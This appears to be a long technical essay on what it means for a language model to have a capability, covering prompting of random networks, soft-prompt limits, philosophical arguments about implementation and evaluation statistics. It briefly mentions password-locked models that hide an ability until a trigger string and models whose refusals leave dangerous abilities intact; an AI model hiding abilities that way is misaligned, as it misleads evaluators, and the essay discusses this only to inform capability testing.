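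Someone computed the squares 0, 1 and 4 beforehand and stored them in the prompt; nothing in the network has to do with squaring. If the last value is 0 instead of 4, the third vector becomes (−2, 10, −8) and the same network returns 0.79. The random weights determine only how the prompt must encode the points and values. The network contributes the exponentials, the averaging and the comparison of the query with each point. This is enough to give sensible answers between the known points. For the query 1.5, the original prompt yields 2.48, compared with a true value of 2.25. The network would therefore score fairly well on held-out points, although it amounts to a general method of interpolation.

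### What the prompt costs

The theorem applies to functions that satisfy |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖^α, where *L* is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. These are the *Hölder* functions, and α = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. The known points and the query come at random from a smooth, bounded surface of dimension *d*, and the known values may contain noise. Hsu and Lai prove that the average squared error is then at most proportional to

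*n*^(−2α/(2α+*d*)) · (log *n*)^(1+3*d*/2)

where *n* is both the number of known points and the number of prompt vectors. Apart from the logarithm, no method that learns from *n* noisy samples can guarantee a better rate for all such functions.

The rate is slow when the inputs have many dimensions. If α = 1 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the squared error takes four times as many prompt vectors on the surface of a sphere, where *d* is 2. It takes 64 times as many in ten dimensions and more than 2,000 times as many in twenty. The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists for every function in the class, but for high-dimensional inputs that prompt may be far too long to use.

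The vectors also have to grow in magnitude, because a smaller bandwidth calls for larger scores. With *w* for the network's width, their magnitude is at most of the order of

*n*^(2/(2α+*d*)) / *w* + √*w*

for a fully random network. Widening the network helps at first, since more weights share the work, but it also strengthens the query's attention to itself, and suppressing that takes a larger β. In their experiments, Hsu and Lai saw the magnitude fall and then rise again as they widened the network.

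Hsu and Lai also tested the construction on a function defined on a sphere, using networks of width 256 and noisy values. The calculated prompts performed almost exactly like the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. They then searched for prompts by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, this worked slightly better than the formula. When all the weights were random, the search found nothing useful, although the formula still produced good prompts. Hsu and Lai attribute this to attention scores too large for gradient methods to handle. An evaluator who relied on the search would have wrongly concluded that this network could not do the task. The failed searches on untrained image networks could have led to the same mistake.

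### A universal computer made from a lookup table

Lewandowski and colleagues mean something different by "any task". A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a *universal* one can run any program written on its tape. They translated a known universal machine into a *Lag system*, a set of rules for rewriting a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds the rule's one or two symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Their system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules.

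A language model can take the place of the rulebook. A small program keeps the string, gives the model the first two symbols and adds the model's answer to the end. Each step depends only on the current pair, so checking that the model answers all 1,857 pairs correctly proves that it will carry out computations of any length correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues made the model deterministic by always taking its most probable token, so that it would give the same answer to a pair every time.

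They first did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a trained model from Google. After Google retired that model, they repeated the work with Llama 4, an openly available model from Meta, so that others could check the result. An automated trial-and-error search, which used the rules the model had got wrong as feedback, found a system prompt (standing instructions placed before each input) with which Llama 4 answered all 1,857 pairs correctly. This system prompt contains the complete set of rules, so at each step the model only has to find a pair of symbols in a list and copy the entry next to it. If the string held a chess program, Llama 4 would play chess this way, but all the knowledge of chess would come from whoever wrote the program.

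An untrained model can't read a list of rules, so Lewandowski and colleagues gave it no system prompt. They represented each symbol by a vector and adjusted these vectors, the *codebook*, by gradient descent while keeping the network's random weights fixed. They stopped once the network's output for every pair of symbols was closest to the vector of the symbol the rule called for. They tried 30 random initializations and three designs: an attention network, a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, and a network that updates some of its own values as it reads. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run succeeded within the 20,000-step limit, some in only about 1,000 steps.

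In these runs, the network combines two vectors into a third in an arbitrary but fixed way. The codebook assigns each symbol a position so that this operation agrees with the rules. The codebook contains about 16,000 adjustable numbers, and the search used all 1,857 rules, with none held out. The network did not need to generalise, because the rules cover every pair that can come up. The loop around the network and the unlimited string turn this memorised table into a universal computer.

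Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's *programmability*, the ease with which a user can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, but is not the source of its computational power. A trained model is easier to program because it accepts instructions in ordinary language, while an untrained one needs a specially fitted codebook. They add that, in principle, any failure to get a computable behaviour from a model can count as a failure of prompting.

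An untrained transformer can be prompted to do almost any task, but only if the prompt is allowed to contain a complete program for the task. By that standard, any model that can look up pairs in a list can do whatever a computer can, so universality doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A more useful measure is programmability, or how much the user has to put in to get the task done, which is most of what people want to know from a capability test.

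### Random transformers with trained embeddings

In the two constructions above, the random network does little more than average or look things up. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) found evidence that it can contribute more. Zhong and Andreas froze the two middle layers of a transformer at their random starting values and trained only the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token and each position, and the *unembedding*, which turns the final vector into a prediction. Training these parts goes further than adding a prompt, because it changes how every token enters the network and how the answer is read.

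They used four tasks with exact answers:

- adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199
- finding the value that belongs to a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced

The table shows median accuracy on test items over ten runs. Width is the number of entries in each vector inside the network.

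| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The trained embeddings can't simply have stored the answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers and Zhong and Andreas trained only about 104,000 parameters for the addition task. Some of the adding must therefore have happened in the random layers. In the marker task, the random network also developed attention patterns like those in fully trained models. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker, and in the second, the query attended to the matching value.

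The parentheses result is weaker evidence because a much simpler network, with a running sum in place of attention, scored 97.3% on that task. The same network scored only 17.7% on the marker task, so attention does seem to matter there.

Zhong and Andreas explain their results by *subspace selection*. A wide random network performs many different computations, each on vectors that point in particular directions. Training the embeddings steers the tokens towards directions in which the network already does something close to the task. This would explain why width matters so much, since a network of width 16 performs far fewer computations. They conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present before training, though whether an ability that needs trained embeddings belongs to the network depends on how we define having an ability.

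The method fails when a task needs many directions at once or a large store of facts. Zhong and Andreas tested how well networks of width 128 could memorise 262,144 random associations. The fully trained network got 80.5% of them right and the random one 4.5%. The random network did worse partly because it had fewer trained parameters, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained network.

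On a collection of simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained network of width 32, but it had about 10 million trained parameters, compared with 0.7 million in the smaller network. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Increasing the number of random layers from two to four made its predictions worse. Zhong and Andreas also trained embeddings to make one random transformer imitate another. This worked when the target was very narrow, but the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32.

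### Tasks that no prompt can teach

Wang and colleagues proved that one special transformer can be prompted to do any task in the class they studied, but also that many ordinary transformers can't. For a single-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, they construct two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it answer correctly.

Both examples end in the same token but begin with different ones, and the network has to give different answers at the last position. What that last token receives from attention is

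*s*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ*q*

where *u*ᵢ comes from the tokens of example *i*, *q* comes from the prompt, and *s*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are positive numbers. Because both examples end in the same token, *q* is the same for both. Now suppose that the correct answers require this sum to point up in the first example and down in the second, and that *u*₁ and *u*₂ are both horizontal. The prompt would have to push upwards and downwards at the same time. A longer prompt changes *q*, but it can't make *q* point both ways.

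Changing the network's weights avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues tested three such pairs of examples on a small transformer. Once the prompt reached a certain length, adding more vectors no longer reduced the error. Training the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately after attention, reduced the error almost to zero.

Wang and colleagues proved two further limits. For any single-layer transformer, there are sets of *n* examples that take at least *n* prompt vectors to fit exactly, as long as *n* is smaller than the width. In networks with many layers, if the weights and prompt vectors are small enough, different inputs always lead to different outputs, so no prompt within that size limit can make the network perform a task in which two inputs share an answer. Larger prompt vectors can remove this obstacle, and when they tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B,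 an early language model from Meta, the prompt's magnitude kept growing until the training error levelled off.

These limits are compatible with the universality theorems, which concern different tasks and different networks. In Hsu and Lai's theorem, each input is a single point, so two inputs that end in the same token are identical and the conflict over the direction of *q* never arises. Their prompts also have both of the drawbacks that Wang and colleagues identified, because they use one vector for every known point, with magnitudes that grow with the number of points. The single-layer limit does not apply to the universal transformer of 2023, which has many layers and weights chosen for the purpose.

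The codebook experiments avoid the limit in another way, by changing the vectors of the input tokens, as the trained embeddings of Zhong and Andreas also do. Wang and colleagues hold those vectors fixed and allow only additions in front of them. The difference matters for the Lag system because its rules include many pairs with the same second symbol and different results, which looks like the case that defeats a soft prompt.

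The limits matter more than the universality theorems for anyone who works with written prompts. Every hard prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, so if no soft prompt can make a model do a task, no wording can either. But a soft prompt may succeed where every written prompt fails, because Hsu and Lai's vectors can take any value, while ordinary tokens are limited to a fixed list of vectors. Neither the two-example limit nor Hsu and Lai's theorem has been extended to networks with many layers, which include all the language models in use.

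## What it takes for a model to have a capability

The universality theorems cause trouble for an ordinary way of thinking about capabilities. If a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with a better one, most people would say that it could do the task all along. By that reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a buffer overflow even while it was failing Meta's version of the test. But if one good input is enough, an absurd conclusion follows:

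1. If some input makes a system do a task reliably, the system has that capability.
2. For nearly any large enough network and a broad class of tasks, some such input exists.
3. So nearly any network has nearly any capability in that class.

Avoiding the conclusion requires giving up a premise. The premise that such inputs exist does have exceptions. For example, no soft prompt can make certain single-layer transformers answer some pairs of examples correctly. But these exceptions have little to do with what people mean by competence, and an untrained network can still do plenty of tasks with the right prompt.

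The claim that one working input is enough is more open to doubt, although it is close to how people in the field talk. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin suggest that it is the working definition in machine learning. The word "reliably" already excludes lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes reliability exact by using the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed computing budget. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the model has the capability, and if it is practically zero, the task is out of reach. A threshold doesn't block the argument, however, because a fitted soft prompt can raise an untrained network's probability of success above it.

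If the conclusion were true, testing models for capabilities would be pointless. A safety case that relied on a model's inability to do something in this class would be wrong before anyone ran an evaluation. A firm comparing two products would find that both had every capability on its list, and that a file of random numbers had them too. Training would add no capabilities, although companies spend billions on it for that purpose.

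### Rocks, waterfalls and lookup tables

Philosophers faced much the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In 1988 Hilary Putnam published a proof that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof and replies to it.

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, so its history from 12:00 to 12:07 divides into seven different one-minute stages. If we label the odd-numbered stages A and the even-numbered ones B, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton would. Under other labels, it would run a different automaton. Putnam concluded that having a mind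 can't be only a matter of running the right program, because then rocks would have minds.

Chalmers objects that the labels describe only what happened in those seven minutes, whereas a real implementation has to obey all of the automaton's rules, including those for states that never came up. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop replied with a weaker claim that concerns only a single run over a finite time.

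Evaluators already guard against something similar by using held-out items. But Chalmers found that his own requirement for running an automaton was easy to meet. Any object with one part that works as a clock and another that works as a dial will run every automaton that takes no input. If the automaton takes input, the object must have a dial, keep a record of all its inputs, and produce the right outputs.

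This has the odd result that a machine that always outputs zero, if given a dial and a record of its inputs, counts as running a program that works out whether each input is prime and then outputs zero anyway. Chalmers therefore also required the program's states to have several parts that can vary separately, each corresponding to its own region of the physical object. A fake could meet this condition only by copying its whole history into every part, which with three parts would make it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

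In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. The water starts in one of many states and ends in another. Someone could label each starting state with a chess position, and the state it leads to with a good move in that position. The waterfall would then match positions to good moves, but only because whoever wrote the labels had already found those moves. Aaronson conjectures that any program that plays chess by consulting a waterfall could be replaced with one that plays equally well without the waterfall, using similar time and memory.

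Complexity theorists have a rule for such cases. They often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. If the translator can solve the second problem itself, it can give the answer without using the first, so the translation proves nothing. They therefore allow only translators too weak to do this, such as ones with very little memory.

The third example is a machine that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous tree, which lists something sensible to say after every possible series of remarks. It would do well on any questions a judge thought of, including new ones, because somebody had prepared replies to all of them. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are. A reply, *Behaviorism and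 psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but finds the fault in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

In the waterfall and lookup table examples, somebody else solved the task before the "test" began. This suggests asking, for any optimized input, whether its builder could have solved the task without the model.

Judging whether a model has a capability requires considering the work that went into the input, including the search for it. A mathematician who types "What is 23 + 34?" could have done the sum, but didn't need to do it to write the question. The adversarial program in the digit experiments can't classify anything by itself, but the search that produced it used labelled digits, and anyone with those could classify a new digit by finding the most similar one in the collection. Whoever calculates a prompt for a random attention layer could also put the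 same points and values into the Nadaraya-Watson formula without using the network.

### Four ways to avoid the conclusion

One could **limit the inputs** that count, for example to ordinary written language. This suits most evaluations, since chatbot users type words and can't send arbitrary vectors. It also excludes the prompts in the proof for random attention layers. But text can carry a complete solution too, as the list of rules in Llama 4's system prompt did. The limit can also exclude inputs that contribute nothing to the solution. For example, researchers have trained password-locked models, which show an ability only after a certain string. Such a model may need a meaningless jumble of letters before it will solve an equation. The limit would exclude this password, even though it contains no mathematics and the model must supply it all.

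Another possibility is to **average over natural prompts** instead of taking the best one. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define capability this way in their paper on what they call the Master Key Hypothesis. They say that model M has a capability if

average over *q* and *p* of *m*(M; *q*, *p*) ≥ τ

where *q* is a question drawn from one distribution, *p* is a prompt drawn from another, *m* is the score, and τ is a baseline that the model must clearly beat. The result must also survive small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) has a similar idea. It groups test items that share the same conditions and looks for a stable pattern in each group, because one failure may come only from an ambiguous question or a misread answer.

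A model's average score across prompts reflects what users will typically see, and it is correctly low for an untrained network. But the average can hide an ability that few prompts bring out. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems with one prompt in a hundred and 5% with each of the others. Its average is 5.9%, but the 95% matters more for a safety evaluation, because anyone who finds the good prompt can get that performance.

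Balasubramanian and colleagues gave Qwen1.5-7B, a small open model, competition mathematics problems without asking for step-by-step reasoning, and it solved 8.0% of them. They then recorded how a larger model's internal activity changed when a prompt did ask for such reasoning, and translated that change into a vector that they added to the small model's activity. With the vector added, the small model solved 20.1% of the problems without further training. They call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out. But if any prompt will do, the universality theorems imply that almost every ability is latent in almost every network, so the definition does little to distinguish networks that have an ability from those that don't.

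The average also depends on who chooses the prompts. A tester could use a hundred rewordings of the method for checking whether a number is divisible by eleven. The average would be high and would stay high if the wording changed, but every prompt would contain the method.

A third response is to **credit the whole chain**. On this view, the score and the capability belong to the model together with its prompt, scaffold, reader and grader, not to the model alone. This accurately describes what a test measures, and it fits products that a company sells as a package. Harding and Sharadin similarly recommend counting parts that stay the same in every evaluation as part of the model. They would treat a very complex scaffold as creating a new model.

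A company that releases a model's weights needs to know what strangers could do with them using prompts and software it never tested. Showing that the model can do a task with one particular prompt and set of software isn't enough to establish this. For example, a random network can classify handwritten digits when given the right adversarial program, but that is no reason to be careful with random networks.

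Testers can sometimes divide the credit by changing one part at a time. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does so for models that take both images and text. It breaks a task into prerequisites and measures

Cap(X; *a*) = P( success on X, when the tester sets the prerequisites to *a* )

The tester can let the model work out the prerequisites itself, supply them correctly, or supply them incorrectly. Suppose a model must read two values from a chart and subtract them. It might succeed 40% of the time unaided, 90% when given the right values, and 10% when given wrong ones. That would mean it subtracts well but reads charts badly. This method works only if the tester knows what the prompt supplied, and nobody can tell that by reading a soft prompt.

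Finally, one could **accept the conclusion and ask how hard the right input is to find**. Capability then becomes a matter of degree, much like the programmability that Lewandowski and colleagues describe, and the obvious difference between Llama 4 and a random network remains. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest that, for retraining, the computation needed to bring out an ability could measure how hard it is to elicit.

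The effort needed to find an input is different from the amount of information it contains about the task. A password of ten random letters is one of about 141 trillion possibilities, so finding it by trial and error would take a great deal of computation, but it contains no information about how to do the task. An answer key takes almost no effort to copy and contains every answer. A tester who measured only the search effort would credit the model that needed the answer key and not the one that needed the password. A measure in bits is one attempt to capture how much information about the task the input contains.

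### What trying means for an untrained network

Harding and Sharadin fix the definition more directly. People often say that someone can do something if they would succeed when they tried, so a good swimmer who stays on the beach can still swim. Block drew a similar line between a *disposition*, which is what a system will do when it receives certain inputs, and a *capacity*, which may also require the right internal state, such as wanting to act. Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea to models by saying that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, its output is reliably correct when that output is best explained as directed at the task.

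They use "trying" as shorthand for the explanation, without assuming that models have intentions, and propose a test for it that uses only behaviour. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, but not otherwise. If a model is adding, changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 34 should change its answer, while "the sum of 23 and 34" should still give 57. If the prompt instead tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, it will get 23 + 34 right, but changing a number won't change its answer, so it wasn't trying to add. The evaluator discards such outputs and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

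The analysis explains why a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can keep the ability to fulfil them, since it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin argue that worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They also argue that testers should compare models under the conditions that suit each one best, and that requiring the model to try will exclude prompts that merely give the answer away.

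The behavioural test excludes a prompt that gives away one answer, but a prompt that supplies a general method is harder to exclude. The untrained image networks discussed earlier are an example. To pass the test, a network should respond in the same way to the many differently written sevens among the held-out digits, and differently to the digits that are not sevens. A network that reads 90% of the held-out digits correctly does this most of the time, so the test counts random weights plus an adversarial program as trying to read digits and usually succeeding.

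Without the program, an untrained network isn't trying to read anything, so the claim that it would succeed if it tried has no clear meaning. Harding and Sharadin discuss the related problem of a model trained so perfectly that it would never attempt a harmful task. They mention an amendment from the philosophical literature that requires some suitable action to be practically available, and suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces the relevant text. For an untrained network, that probability is tiny with an ordinary prompt but may be high with one optimized for the network, so whether the network has the capability again depends on which inputs are allowed.

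The definitions disagree most clearly about two systems, an untrained network with a fitted soft prompt and a trained model that needs a password.

| A model has a capability if … | Untrained network, fitted soft prompt | Trained model, password |
|---|---|---|
| some input makes it succeed reliably | Yes | Yes |
| it succeeds on average over natural prompts | No | No |
| under some conditions, it succeeds when it "tries" (behavioural test) | Yes | Yes |
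| some input makes it succeed, and the builder could not have solved the task without the model | No | Yes |

Only the last definition gives the answers an evaluator needs. It keeps the sensible part of the original premise, that one good input can reveal an ability, but excludes inputs whose builders had already done the work. It is also the hardest to apply, since it requires judging what someone could have done with the same data.

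### Looking inside the network

Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not be enough and that evaluators may have to examine a model's internal processing. To check whether a network really adds, evaluators could look for the steps of addition in it, but the same problem arises there.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies a common method for showing that a network follows a given algorithm. For example, the sentence "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a pen to" should continue with "Ann". An algorithm could work out whether the giver was named first or second, then choose the other person. To check whether a network does this, a researcher looks for a part of its internal activity that seems to record the giver's position. The researcher then copies that part from a run on one sentence into a run on another and sees whether the network's answer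 changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

The recorded information may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first trains an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activity into the variables of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input. A successful match with such a map is therefore no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

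Their experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task. The two smallest language models they tested never learned the task with the two names, but a complicated map could still match them to the algorithm. For models with random weights, the match was essentially perfect. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of items are of the same type (both equal or both unequal), the algorithm's predictions held more than 80% of the time in an untrained network.

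The alignment map plays the same role here as an optimized input. Researchers train it on the task, and a powerful enough map can itself learn the task. Chalmers warned of this problem in 1996. He argued that if an arbitrary overall mapping can define a system's parts, then requiring the parts to be separate is no longer a meaningful constraint. He therefore tied each part to its own physical region.

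Restricting the type of map helps. When the maps could only rotate or reflect the network's activity, which makes them linear, the match with the algorithm improved during training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But this restriction relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a large pretrained language model that stores an algorithm's variables non-linearly, although a small network trained to repeat sequences does. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps can also learn some of the task. Testing the maps on new material was a better check, because the complicated ones failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in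 training.

### Four cases

A student can get full marks in a test on capital cities by copying from a crib sheet that lists them, but this shows only an ability to look things up. The sheet's author could have filled in the answers without the student. With a sheet of physics formulas, the student still has to choose a formula and put in the numbers to work out how long a particular ball takes to fall. A student who does this can apply physics, though perhaps not derive it.

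A calculator has the capability to multiply, even though a beginner may need the manual to use it. The manual only explains which keys to press, and someone who couldn't multiply 4,827 by 913 could have written it.

**A base model given three examples** is much more like the calculator than the crib sheet. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it may respond to a film review by writing another review. Given three reviews marked positive or negative, it may go on to classify a fourth. The examples convey the task, but they can't teach anyone to understand reviews. A person who knew no English would learn almost nothing from them, so the model must have supplied the knowledge of language. If the examples instead illustrate an invented rule, such as writing every second word backwards, the prompt supplies the rule, and the model should be credited with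 inferring and applying it.

A random network with a long soft prompt usually resembles the student with the list of capitals. The prompt comes from a search that uses labelled examples, and someone with the same examples could have done the task another way. The network supplies a general way of combining numbers that would work just as well for another task, so the capability belongs to the chain rather than the network.

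The random transformers that added ten-digit numbers are harder to judge, because their random layers did part of the computation. But wide random transformers usually succeeded at this task, so the ability to contribute to addition does not seem specific to any one set of weights.

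## How much of a test score the input alone can supply

An input can supply the answers to a test only if they fit inside it. Information theory measures their size in *bits*, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If the right option on a four-option question is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, specifying it takes 2 bits, and an answer key for 100 such questions takes 200 bits. The number of bits an input can carry therefore limits how many answers it could contain, regardless of which questions the model could answer without it.

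### The room in a written prompt

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Five tokens carry at most 78 bits, which is enough for the answers to 39 four-option items at two bits each. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) uses the same kind of counting to prove that some long answers stay improbable under every short prompt of the permitted length, because there are more long answers than short prompts.

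Real prompts fall far short of this limit. Reaching it would require nearly every one of the roughly 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts to produce a different pattern of answers. Language models aren't trained to do this, and many prompts will leave a model's answers unchanged. Even if every pattern had its own prompt, someone would still have to find the right one, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about ten billion years.

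Prompts in ordinary language contain even less information, because their words are partly predictable. Suppose a language model gives each token of a 20-token instruction a probability of about 1 in 16. The instruction then takes about 80 bits to specify, compared with 312 for 20 arbitrary tokens. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) uses this to bound how far a prompt's score can drop on new items. The guarantee is strongest for prompts that do well on the training items and to which a language model assigns high probability.

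### Cramming a text into one vector

A soft prompt can hold much more information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model, put a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and used gradient descent to find the vector that made the model predict the text token by token. They counted a text as stored if the model got more than 99% of its tokens right. One vector could make Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, reproduce up to 1,568 tokens, or more than a thousand words.

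The model supplied some of this itself. The texts came from old books, which it may have seen in training, and a language model can predict much of ordinary prose. Kuratov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with fan fiction published after October 2024, and with words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. Random words have no grammar or plot to help the model, so the vector has to supply nearly everything.

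| Text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Extra tokens right because of the vector | Bits supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The last two columns are averages. The number of bits is the drop in the model's total uncertainty about the text. The vector supplies roughly 4,500 to 4,900 bits whatever the kind of text, but these cover more text when it is ordinary prose, because the model can predict the rest. In principle, 4,500 bits are enough to encode the answers to more than 2,200 four-option items.

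Even so, the models used only a small part of each vector's theoretical capacity. A vector in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, while the measured gain on books was about 2,100 bits. With 16 vectors, the same model reproduced 7,168 tokens, compared with 512 for one.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the 99% criterion. Kuratov and colleagues had given the model the correct text up to each point and checked only the next token. The few mistakes left under that check were mostly in the first two tokens, and when a model continues from its own output, one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. With 1,568 tokens stored in one vector, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of them right when it was given the correct preceding text, but only 40% on average when it continued from its own output.

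Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time, continuing only once the model could reproduce everything so far without error. The texts reached 1,438 tokens on average, all of which the model could generate by itself, so the capacity is real and only a little smaller than first reported.

However, a crammed vector does not seem to hold the text in a form that the model can use. If it did, putting the vector in front of the same text should do no harm. Tarasov and colleagues tried this on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would score 25%. In a test where the model had to write out its answers, a crammed vector reduced accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector did little damage. Blocking the vector's influence in the first few layers restored the HellaSwag score but also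 stopped the model from reproducing the text. Tarasov and colleagues call this "brittle steering", because the vector forces the model along one sequence of tokens and disrupts its other abilities.

The cramming experiments don't show whether a soft prompt can work as an answer key for a test. Their vectors were optimized to reproduce a text, whereas a soft prompt trained on test items is optimized to answer questions.

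How much a vector can store also depends on the frozen model that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the experiment. With Qwen3-8B, one vector held 119 tokens when the model had a single layer, 304 with four layers, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The narrower Qwen3-4B held less at every depth, from 79 tokens with one layer to 512 with all of them. They conclude that capacity rises with depth and width, although their smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, held more with eight layers (455 tokens) than with all 24 (335). All of these models were trained, so the figures do not apply to random weights.

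### A limit for every transformer

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, proved a limit on what any transformer can memorize through a soft prompt. Given a list of inputs and an arbitrary output for each, they ask how long the list can be before no prompt produces all the outputs. The proof makes three assumptions:

- No input or output vector is longer than *r*.
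- A small change in the input changes the output by at most *L* times as much.
- An output counts as correct if it is within a distance ε of the target.

The proof works by counting. Prompts that are very close together produce almost the same outputs, so all the possible prompts fall into a finite number of groups, each good for only one list of outputs. If there are more distinct lists than groups, some lists have no prompt. This happens once the number of pairs exceeds

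(*m*ₚ / *m*) · log(3*Lr*/ε) / log(*r*/3ε)

where *m*ₚ is the number of prompt vectors and *m* the number of vectors in each output. Beyond this point, the share of lists that a prompt can produce shrinks exponentially with every added pair.

For example, with 20 prompt vectors, outputs of one vector each, an *r* 30 times ε, and an *L* of 100, the limit is about 79 pairs. In a deep network *L* may be enormous, because the sensitivities of the layers can multiply, but even an *L* of 10³⁰ raises the limit to only about 639 pairs. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the limit. Meyer and colleagues also proved a ceiling that no prompt can exceed, however long.

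The outputs in this theorem are whole vectors, which take far more information to specify than a letter from A to D, so the limit for multiple-choice answers is much higher. The theorem also concerns arbitrary lists. If the outputs instead follow a rule the network can already apply, a short prompt may be enough for a list of any length.

A follow-up paper, *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), derived a similar limit from the finite precision of a network's numbers and compared it with cramming experiments. As predicted, success stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. The simplest form of the limit was about 8 to 20 times higher than the measured capacity. A more realistic description of the vectors that models use reduced the gap to about 5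 to 11 times.

### The luckiest of 1,000 prompts

An input can also raise a score without storing any answers. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts on 100 four-option items, and the model guesses independently each time. The prompts average 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3, but the best of the 1,000 will typically score 39 or 40. On 100 new items, that prompt will score about 25. The distortion is proportionally larger on a shorter test. On 30 items, the average is 7.5, but the best prompt will typically get 15 or 16 right, at least half of the test.

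Choosing the winning prompt from 1,000 candidates supplies some information about the answers, even though nobody wrote answers into it. The choice can supply at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Ten bits can state only five answers, which would give a score of about 29 with guesses on the other 95 items. Yet the score rose by 14 or 15. This is possible because the same amount of information raises the score more by shifting many guesses slightly towards the right answer than by fixing a few completely. For the same reason, a five-token prompt with 78 bits could in principle raise the score on 100 items to about 75, although it can state only 39 answers.

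The 10-bit limit applies only if the tester draws up the list of prompts beforehand. Suppose a search instead runs for ten rounds and picks the best of 100 new rewrites in each. It also tries 1,000 prompts, but its choices can carry up to ten times log₂ 100, or 66 bits. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, use this kind of accounting to limit how misleading the winner's score can be. If a tester picks the best of *M* prompts on *k* items, then with 95% confidence its score exceeds its true accuracy by no more than

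√( (ln *M* + ln 20) / 2*k* )

For 1,000 prompts and 100 items, this correction is 22 percentage points. If the search could have picked any five-token prompt, it is 53 points, which leaves almost no guarantee. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also warns that guarantees based on the number of possible prompts can become meaningless when there are few examples. A score on new items needs no such correction, however many prompts the tester tried.

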